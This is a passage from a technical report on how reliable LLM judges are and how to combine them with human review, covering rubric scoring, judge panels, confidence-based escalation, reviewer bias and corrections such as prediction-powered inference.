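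Most of these judgements are less clear-cut than a film budget. They are more like the marking of German law exams, where even experts disagree widely. In an earlier study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked the same 15 answers, and only 42% of the grades were within one point of the answer's average grade on the 18-point scale.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to mark solutions to such exams on ten dimensions, including whether the solution identifies the legal issues, cites the right law and reaches the right result. The rubric follows the method German law students learn. To decide whether taking a bicycle was theft, for instance, a student states the rule, defines its terms (such as "property belonging to another"), applies them to the bicycle and draws a conclusion. Each step is visible in the text, so the judge can mark it separately. The judge also receives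 a reference solution.

The researchers validated the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three experts marked each solution without knowing its origin. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' average, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. Its marks differed from the experts' average by 10.8 points out of 100, while the gap between the highest and lowest expert marks averaged 23.9 points. If marks follow a bell curve, that gap suggests that a fourth expert would have been roughly 13 points from the average of the other three. By this measure, the judge did about as well as another expert.

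The judge compared less well with human reviewers on solutions written by language models, which make up most of what an LLM benchmark has to grade. The researchers calculated the share of reviewers whom the judge matched or beat, with a small allowance in its favour. On human-written solutions the share was 60%, enough to pass the test, though with only five reviewers the true value could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. On LLM-written solutions the share was zero, using the case author's mark as the standard. All six judges the researchers tried showed this drop. Perhaps fluent writing hid gaps in the argument. Some of the strongest models wrote more than 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for applying the law to the facts.

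The study did not compare scoring on the ten dimensions with giving a single overall mark, so it doesn't show how much the dimensions contributed. The judge also disagreed with the experts more when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference, and a detailed rubric didn't remove this problem.

### Tying each score to the text

A judge may interpret even a good rubric differently from one prompt to the next. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tried to prevent this with a system called RULERS. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence. The system then locks the checklist so the judge applies the same version to every text.

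The judge scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. A program checks the evidence against the text where it can, for example by confirming that a quoted sentence appears there. If an essay gets 2, 2, 1 and 0 on four items about its argument, it has 5 of the 8 available points. On a scale from 1 to 6, that is about 4.1, which rounds to 4.

In the last step, the system adjusts the results to a human scale, using 200 human-scored texts to learn how to combine the parts and how strict the final scores should be. The table shows agreement with human scores on argumentative essays, measured by weighted kappa.

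| Judge model | One overall score | Best of four other methods | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

A small Llama model using RULERS agreed with people far better than GPT-4o giving one overall score. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since only RULERS had the 200 human scores to learn from, but Hong and colleagues report that the locked checklist and the evidence also contributed to the gain. On summaries the advantage was smaller, at 0.42 against 0.34 for GPT-4o, and with both Llama models another method did better than RULERS.

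Checking a quotation proves that the passage exists, but not that it supports the score. In the Mumbai loan decision, a judge could cite the rupee symbol as evidence of cultural sensitivity, and the citation would pass the check. Omissions are even harder to check, because the judge has nothing to quote when a letter leaves out a customary expression of sympathy. RULERS was tested only on essays, summaries and short texts generated from data, so its value for ethical or cultural judgements is unknown. The quotations would at least help a human reviewer see where a bad verdict came from.

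### Panels of judges

A panel addresses the errors of individual judges by having several models vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, so the second and third judges add cost without improving accuracy.

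Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven developers had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. To express how much information the panel provides, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the first dataset, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Even a panel of unlimited size with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

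| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

The best judge matched or beat the panel, but Kohli identified it using the human labels. A developer without labels might pick a weaker one. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel still gave some protection against picking a weak judge.

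The sentences were often ambiguous, and some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a minority of people would defend. Human annotators also tended to err on the same items, but much less than the models did (the same calculation gave them 5.79 effective votes on MNLI), so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

Choosing models from different developers doesn't eliminate shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the errors they shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more errors in common, so using a panel may help less as judges improve. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite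 having no publicly stated link.

The pattern also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge without a reference answer also has to work out what is correct, so it might approve the same common mistake.

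### Does agreement between models show that they are right?

Agreement among automated judges is some evidence that their verdict is right. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, while the majority was right on only about 63% of the rest. But if the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time.

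Checking a model's confidence may not reveal these mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions with high confidence. The finding is tentative because the sample had only 46 questions and the overlap in wrong answers was not statistically significant.

For this reason, the 90% agreement between verifiers in CL-bench mainly shows that they apply the criteria consistently. The human check is better evidence of accuracy, despite its flaws. Similarly, replacing the judge in *BenGER* hardly changed the ranking of 12 AI systems (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97), yet none of the six judges could stand in for an expert when grading LLM-written solutions.

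Weighting the judges differently does little to correct shared errors. Even with access to the correct labels, the aggregation methods in Kohli's study closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. The tuned juries in the Rwandan study also matched clinicians on at most one more criterion than the best single judge. Combining different kinds of evidence seems more promising. A program that compares dates and a model that assesses tone are unlikely to fail for the same reason, though these studies did not test such a panel.

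### Judges trained in the field

A judge trained in the relevant field might supply any knowledge that general models all lack. The Rwandan study included one such model, MedGemma, but it agreed with the clinicians on fewer criteria than Claude, a general model, did. MedGemma's training may have taught it medicine but not what these particular clinicians expect from an answer.

Another approach is to train a model on experts' marks, and the adjustment step in RULERS is a simple version of this. Such training improves agreement with the experts who supplied the marks, but it may also reproduce their preferences. A judge trained on one law faculty's marks could be poor at judging answers from another. To test whether the training is worth the expense, developers would have to give the trained judge and a general model the same expert rubric, then compare both with qualified people who did not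 supply the training marks.

### The designs compared

| Design | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code plus an LLM judge | Factual slips, and serious breaches that minor merits outweigh | Zou and colleagues trained better agents with it, but did not isolate the verifier's effect | The judge may miss a red line or see one that isn't there |
| Tests with known verdicts | Undetected faults in the verifier or the official labels | Zhang and colleagues found faults in the official verifier on 57 of 146 τ²-bench tasks | Contested cases have no known verdict |
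| Expert rubric | Vague criteria | Nagl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 with experts in German law | Weak results on LLM-written solutions, and strict errors add up when every criterion must pass |
| Evidence-anchored scoring | Shifting interpretations and scores that nobody can trace | Hong and colleagues raised agreement on essays from 0.49 to 0.71 with GPT-4o | A genuine quotation may be irrelevant, and an omission can't be quoted |
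| Panel of judges | Errors peculiar to one model | Kohli found that a panel beat the average judge on MNLI, but hardly the best one | Shared errors, which also make unanimity look more convincing than it is |
| Domain-trained judge | Missing specialist knowledge | MedGemma matched Rwandan clinicians on 3 of 11 criteria | Whether training on expert marks beats a general model with a good rubric |

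## When should a person decide instead of the verifier?

None of these designs helps much when every available model lacks the relevant knowledge, or when people have yet to settle what the rule should be. A person then has to do some of the work, but need not read every output. Suppose a funeral home has an LLM draft letters of condolence and an automated judge check them. The staff could write the judge's criteria and make sure the test letters are realistic. Once the judge is in use, they could decide the cases it is unsure about and reread some of the letters it passed. The preparation takes roughly the same effort however many letters follow, while the later work grows with the number of letters.

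### Residents and a model check the same test

Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) divided the checking of test items in *HearsayBench* between people and a model. The benchmark has 400 requests for advice from people who can't use rights they hold on paper, and the requests never state the obstacle. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. She lives in Afghanistan, which bars girls over twelve from secondary school. A chatbot has to infer the obstacle and suggest something she can actually do.

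The researchers wrote the requests themselves, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. Drafts written by models stated the obstacle outright, hid it too well or described the situation from an outsider's perspective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then filtered out any of the researchers' requests that stated the obstacle or contained giveaway words. Current or recent residents of each region judged whether a reader could work out the situation and whether the request sounded natural. This split is sensible because giveaway words are visible in the text, while naturalness depends on how people in that region talk.

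Fifty-seven residents from 37 countries checked a random sample of 200 requests. They read each request without its intended situation and said who they thought had written it, then saw the situation and judged the wording. They recognised the situation in 189 of the 200 requests (94.5%), including 69 of the 80 in the first round (86.3%). If both figures count the same thing, they recognised all 120 in the second round. If the unchecked half of the benchmark resembles the sample, residents would not recognise the situation in about 11 of its requests.

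The researchers recruited the residents through university communities of international students. These students may know a country's laws and customs well without having lived there as a bonded labourer or a stateless person, so they may have missed some mistakes about those lives.

An LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the chatbots' advice. On a subset, its scores agreed with those of annotators from the regions at a kappa of 0.81. When it scored possible harm, the judge had the full description of the hidden circumstances, so people had already supplied much of the local knowledge it would otherwise have had to infer.

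### How escalation works

In the Rwandan study, clinicians cost about 75 times as much per response as the most expensive judge. A developer who can't afford to have people read everything will want to send them the cases the judge is most likely to get wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to select these cases that comes with a statistical guarantee. Its judges compare two answers and predict which one people prefer.

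The method first estimates how confident the judge should be. When GPT-4-turbo, acting as the judge, was asked directly for its confidence, its answers differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of about 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues instead gave the judge five examples of one annotator's past choices and had it predict that annotator's next choice. They repeated this for five annotators and averaged the predicted probabilities, which reduced the average gap to about 10 points. For example, if the simulated annotators prefer answer A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.70.

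The developer then uses human-labelled comparisons, typically 500, to set a confidence threshold. The judge keeps the items above the threshold and abstains on the rest. For each possible threshold, the method counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items it would keep. Because a low count could be luck, it also calculates an upper limit for the true rate:

upper limit = largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ d) ≥ δ

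Here n is the number of labelled items kept, d is the number of disagreements, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, usually 10%.

Suppose a developer will tolerate disagreement on 10% of the kept items. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge keeps 200 labelled items and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so this threshold passes. At 0.8, the judge keeps 300 items and disagrees on 26, or 8.7%, but the upper limit is about 11.1%, so this threshold fails. The method starts with a strict threshold and lowers it step by step until one fails, then uses the last one that passed, here 0.9.

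This caution makes a large difference. In tests on pairs of summaries with a 90% agreement target, Jung and colleagues' method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, while choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone met it in only 47.5%.

When a judge abstains, the item goes to a stronger judge with its own confidence threshold. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B judged each item first, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if needed. If none of them is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. Jung and colleagues escalate only to stronger models, but a developer could pass the remaining items to people.

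Having people review only the cases the judges leave undecided could still be a lot of work. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement, the three judges decided 63.2% of the comparisons. At that rate, a million comparisons would leave 368,000 for people. These items also tend to be harder for people. In a separate sample with several annotators per item, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on items where the judges had abstained, compared with 90.2% on the others. A single reviewer's verdict on a referred case may therefore be only one of several reasonable opinions, and some cases will need more than one rater.

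### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee has the form

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the threshold and α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. It holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If α is 15% and δ is 10%, then at least nine times out of ten, a developer who follows the procedure will get a judge that agrees with people on at least 85% of the items it keeps.

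The guarantee holds on average over the kept items, not for any particular item or kind of item. Where several people rated an item, "people" means their majority label, so the guarantee can't be fairer than the pool of raters. It also assumes that new items resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild breach of this assumption by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The judges still met the target in more than 90% of runs. A new language or community would be a much bigger change.

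### Later tests of the guarantee

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer judges. The target was 85% agreement, which the method should have met in at least 90% of runs. The table shows the results for a sequence of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The last column shows the results for Jin and colleagues' own version, which trains a small network to estimate confidence.

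| What the judges compared | Items decided | Runs that met the target | With the trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to instructions (AlpacaEval) | 34.1% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot conversations (Chatbot Arena) | 51.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 45.8% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 31.0% | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The method did worst on the dataset closest to ethical judgement, where the trained estimator helped only a little. With a second sequence of judges, the original method fell short of the 90% mark on all four datasets, with rates between 37.0% and 74.0%.

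Jin and colleagues blame the confidence estimates, because judges sometimes agree with people less often when the judges are more confident. But this alone shouldn't break the guarantee. If the method really stops at the first threshold that fails, badly ordered confidence should only make it keep fewer items. Part of the shortfall may come from measuring agreement on a limited set of test items, since a judge whose true agreement is exactly 85% would miss the target in about half of the runs. But that can't explain a rate of 37%. Another possible cause is the choice of starting threshold. The strictest thresholds keep too few items to pass, so a program has to start lower, and choosing where to start after looking at the labels could weaken the guarantee.

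Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found a similar problem when judges had to pick the best of ten answers instead of two. The target was 81% agreement, and the original method met it in 48% to 70% of runs, depending on the judge and the dataset. In the researchers' two-step version, the judge first drew up a shortlist likely to contain the answer people preferred, then picked an answer only if it had a clear lead over the rest of the shortlist. This version met the target in 90% to 97% of runs. The two papers share two authors and each promotes its own alternative, so an independent test would be valuable.

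*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a related method that tries a second mode of evaluation on uncertain items before abstaining. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the target in every configuration tested, but the paper leaves subjective judgements to future work.

### When the average hides a community

Suppose a judge receives 1,000 items, each labelled by people from the community it concerns. The judge abstains on 300 items and agrees with the labels on 95% of the other 700.

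| | Items kept | Agreements | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One community | 70 | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 630 | 616 | 14 | 97.8% |
| Total | 700 | 665 | 35 | 95% |

The community accounts for 10% of the kept items but 60% of the disagreements. The judge is wrong on 30% of the community's items, even though it comfortably meets the guarantee of 90% agreement overall.

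Escalation based on confidence doesn't catch these errors because the judge was confident in its verdicts. A judge that lacks information about a custom may have nothing to lower its confidence, and the same may be true of the judges that overrated the Xichangana stories. Simulated annotators might expose some of these errors, but only if they include simulated members of the community.

The developer may already have enough labels to discover the problem, but someone has to record which community each item concerns and calculate the rates for each community separately. If the 500 labelled items have the same make-up as the 1,000, the judge would keep about 35 from this community and get ten or eleven of them wrong. A community a tenth of the size would contribute only three or four kept items, which is too few. Establishing 90% agreement with 90% confidence takes 22 kept items even if the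 judge makes no mistakes.

Until there are enough labels, the developer could refer all of that community's items to people who belong to it. The community would probably wait longer for decisions than everyone else, but the decisions would be better.

### Auditing the verdicts that the judge was sure of

Since the judge doesn't refer its confident mistakes, people can find them only by checking some of its accepted verdicts. A random audit may not be enough. In the constructed case, 100 items drawn at random from the 700 would include about five disagreements, three of them from the community, and a developer could dismiss those three as bad luck. Auditing 50 items from the community and 50 from everyone else would turn up about 15 disagreements in the first group and one in the second.

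Some form of human checking is common in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners in 2025 about 86 AI agents in use or being piloted. They report that 74% of the deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation, supplemented by LLM judges and other methods. They also report that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In interviews, developers described experts who act as the final check on an agent's work.

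These figures come largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and mainly concern business tasks such as finance and customer care. They also don't show how carefully people checked, or whether they formed their own view before reading the model's answer.

### Reviewers who follow the model's suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model's suggestions influence the people who review them. The researchers recruited 410 crowdworkers for several versions of a labelling task. In the main version, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

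Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were shown on screen. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The workers didn't save any time, but they felt more confident in their answers.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the excerpts appeared to show. Workers without them found 4 excerpts, out of 200, in which people had based their vaccine decisions on data, while workers with them found 19.

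When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions, its average F1 was 0.47. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. The study has no expert answer key, so some of the suggestions may have corrected human oversights. But the second score isn't an independent check on GPT-4, because GPT-4 helped to produce the labels it was scored against. The workers were not specialists, and people who know the subject might resist bad suggestions better.

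It is probably safest for a reviewer to record a verdict on a referred case before reading the judge's verdict and evidence, as in *HearsayBench*, where residents committed to an answer before they saw the intended one. These may then point to something the reviewer missed. Knowing that a case was referred is also a hint, because it means the judge's verdict was uncertain. Mixing referred cases with accepted ones would hide this, and reviewing the accepted ones would also serve as an audit.

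### Reviewers who know only part of the subject

An independent reviewer can still miss the main fault. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Tallam argues that officials can tell whether an answer quotes a rule correctly, while citizens can tell whether they could follow the instructions, and that neither group can replace the other.

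The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a developer should choose a reviewer who knows about the question in doubt. A doctor can check a dose but may not know whether a patient in another region could afford the medicine. If a case raises both questions, it needs two reviewers, each answering only the one they know about.

Reviewers should also be able to decline to judge a case. Otherwise, a guess is recorded as a human verdict and may later help set the automated judge's threshold. Iranmanesh and colleagues discarded any request for which a resident reported low confidence, and Jung and colleagues let annotators skip comparisons they had no idea how to judge.

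### Criteria that change along the way

Reviewers often discover what they want from an output only after reading several. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in 2024. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab have since seen it in user studies, where people's criteria depended on the context and changed as they read more outputs. People also had to trade off competing values, such as empathy and efficiency.

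The MetricMate tool lets a user start with a broad criterion, break it down into smaller statements that an LLM judge can test, and revise them after seeing examples that pass or fail. The user doesn't need a set of correct answers to begin with. This makes it easier to start, but the tool therefore can't show whether the revised criteria are better than the old ones.

A change in criteria can make the escalation threshold outdated, because the threshold depends on earlier labels. Suppose the funeral home's staff have labelled 300 letters when they notice that some mention the cause of death, which upsets families. Once they add a criterion against it, some of the 300 labels are wrong, and a threshold based on them would let the judge pass letters that the staff would reject. The staff have to recheck the 300 letters and set the threshold again.

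Some changes make the standard worse. After reading hundreds of bland letters, a reviewer may stop objecting to blandness, and the criteria drift towards whatever the model writes. Staff can test for this by mixing a few of the earliest letters, without their old labels, into the current batch. If a letter that failed in the first week now passes and nobody can explain why, the reviewer has probably got used to the model's style.

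## How can a small set of human labels correct a verifier's results?

People can use a few hundred labels to correct a verifier's total, even though most of its individual verdicts stay unchanged. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, 200 of which break a rule, and the verifier misses 80 of those. A developer who uses the labels to work out how often the verifier misses a violation can estimate that there were about 200, but can't tell which of the passed replies are the 80 it missed. The corrected total is useful for comparing models or tracking a problem over time, but not for deciding whether to send a particular reply.

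### Correcting the observed rate

The correction depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, which is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Its flags consist of the violations it catches and the acceptable outputs it flags by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

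Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 16% of outputs, the true rate is (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 20%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges.

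The raw rate can also be too high. With the same judge, a true rate of 2% shows up as 6.1%, because the false alarms outnumber the violations it catches. A true rate of 40% shows up as 27%. Raw rates therefore understate the difference between a good model and a bad one, in this case by reducing a gap of 38 points to 21.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the observed rate, so an error of one percentage point becomes 1.8 points if J is 0.55 and 10 points if J is 0.1.

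### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), which works for scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts. It starts with the judge's average over all items and adds its average error on a random subset that people have labelled:

estimate = average verdict on all items + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled items

A violation counts as 1 and an acceptable output as 0. Suppose the judge flags 16% of 10,000 outputs, and people label a random 200 of them:

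| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find a violation | 23 | 15 | 38 |
| People find none | 8 | 154 | 162 |
| Total | 31 | 169 | 200 |

In the sample of 200 outputs, people found 38 violations and the judge flagged 31, so the judge undercounted by 7/200, or 3.5 points. Adding this to the 16% of all outputs that the judge flagged gives an estimate of 19.5%. The human labels alone would give 19%. PPI gives a higher figure because the judge flagged only 15.5% of the sample, which suggests that the sample had slightly fewer violations than the rest.

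A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), puts a weight λ (lambda) on the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the labelled items)

A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The method picks the value that makes the confidence interval narrowest, which is about 0.65 here. If the true rate is 20%, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
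|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 16.0% | 15.3–16.7% |
| 200 human labels alone | 19.0% | 13.6–24.4% |
| Rate correction | 19.9% | 12.4–27.4% |
| PPI | 19.5% | 14.8–24.2% |
| PPI++ | 19.3% | 15.0–23.7% |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. The rate correction does worse than using no judge, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that 38 of 200 random outputs were violations. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large random samples, PPI is at least as precise as the rate correction. It also shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, no method of this kind can beat a well-tuned PPI++.

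Ordinary PPI narrows the interval only if the judge labels many more items than people do and its errors vary less than the human labels. In the example, the variances are 0.114 for the errors and 0.154 for the labels. The second condition can fail when violations are rare. At a true rate of 2%, the same judge would make the PPI interval about 1.7 times as wide as the one from human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this widening by lowering λ, but the judge then contributes very little.

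### How many labels does a judge save?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives a formula for planning a study:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − ρ²) × (1 − π)/π]

Here n* is the number of human labels the study would need without a judge, N is the number of items the judge rates, and π is the share of those items that people also label. The squared correlation ρ² measures how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones. If a study would need 200 labels without a judge, ρ² is 0.70 and the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human labels are enough. Having the judge rate more items can't reduce this number below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. The judge in the constructed example has a ρ² of about 0.36, so the same study would need about 129 human labels if that judge rated 10,000 items.

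These savings are calculated and rely on an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. Tests on real data have been less encouraging. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. With the rate correction, none gave a more precise result than the same number of human labels used alone. According to their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to improve on human labels alone, even at the most favourable true rate of 50%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did meet the formula's condition for improvement.

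Chen and colleagues used votes from the same site to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They gave each method human labels for 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 labels) and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval from raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with the rate correction. The ordinary formula for a proportion, applied to the human labels alone, gives a width of about 23 to 26 points, so these judges apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and λ may also be hard to set with so few labels.

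*The RAT* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to 200 human-labelled samples also helped little there, because the model accepted too many bad answers. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports better results on four sets of short texts, where PPI and a related method came closer on average to the reference results than a small number of expert labels did alone.

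Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with human labels (ρ²) is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By this rule, the judge of German law exams would be worth using, since its correlation with experts was 0.76 (ρ² = 0.58). GPT-4o's ratings of ethical guidance, with a correlation of 0.339 (ρ² = 0.11), would be too poor to use. The judges of the African health stories would be worth using for the Luo stories but too poor to use for the AmaXhosa ones.

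When a judge does worse on some items than on others, people can label more of those items. Kim gives an example with 500 items where ρ² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3. Matching 200 human labels takes at least 94 labels, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Labelling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 by the same formula, so the saving is small. The analysis must also weight the labels to correct for the unequal sampling.

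### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often check that an automated judge agrees well with people, then run their statistics on its raw scores. Arawjo found that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

A judge's scores can correlate almost perfectly with people's and still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 essays from each of two writing tools, and people would score the two tools equally on average. The judge's scores match the human ones exactly, except that it adds one point out of 100 to every essay from the first tool, perhaps because those essays are longer. If human scores have a standard deviation of 10, the judge's correlation with people is above 0.99, yet about 60% of such studies would find a statistically significant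 difference between the tools. If the judge also had a large random error, with a standard deviation of 30, only about 11% would, because the noise would usually hide the bias. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses human labels to estimate and correct the judge's error, would remove the extra point on average, provided people label essays from both tools.

### Labels that come from the wrong outputs

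Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 also grades replies in a second language, where its sensitivity is only 0.40. The true rate is again 20% and the specificity is still 0.95, so the judge flags 12% of the replies. A developer who reuses the first language's correction gets 0.07 / 0.55, or about 12.7%, and may conclude that the chatbot behaves better in the second language. The correct sensitivity gives 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%.

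PPI fails here too, but other mismatches affect the two methods differently. The table shows the estimate each method would give with very large samples when the true rate is 20%.

| Labelled outputs | Outputs to estimate | Rate correction | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the first language | First language | 20% | 20% |
| First language, half of them violations by design | First language | 20% | 33.5% |
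| Random sample of the first language | Second language | 12.7% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues point out that the rate correction still works if the share of violations changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is its main advantage over PPI, and makes it suitable for a developer who has deliberately collected many violations. But sensitivity can change even within one language, for example if a new model's violations are harder to spot.

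Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with real models. Mistral Large judged the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A rate correction shared by both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference.

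A shared correction can be misleading even when the values of J are similar. On maths questions, the two models were practically tied and the data didn't rule out equal values of J, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Changing the judge's prompt can also make a correction outdated. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of accepted and rejected examples in the prompt. Mostly accepted examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one dataset and 15.6 on another, while mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect. After changing the prompt or the judge model, a developer should rerun the judge on the same labelled outputs and recalculate the correction, using the existing human labels.

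Labels from escalated cases can't replace a random sample, because they cover only the outputs the judge was unsure about. Developers also shouldn't reuse the labels they used to tune the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions only make PPI less precise, but PPI is valid only if the predictions are made independently of the labelled data. A judge will probably make fewer errors on the outputs it was tuned on than on others, so the correction will be too small.

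### When the human labels are in dispute

The main objection to both methods is that they treat the human label as the truth. If the raters miss an insult that the judge flags, the correction counts the flag as a false alarm. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. Guerdan and colleagues argue that PPI estimates become questionable when items have no single correct label.

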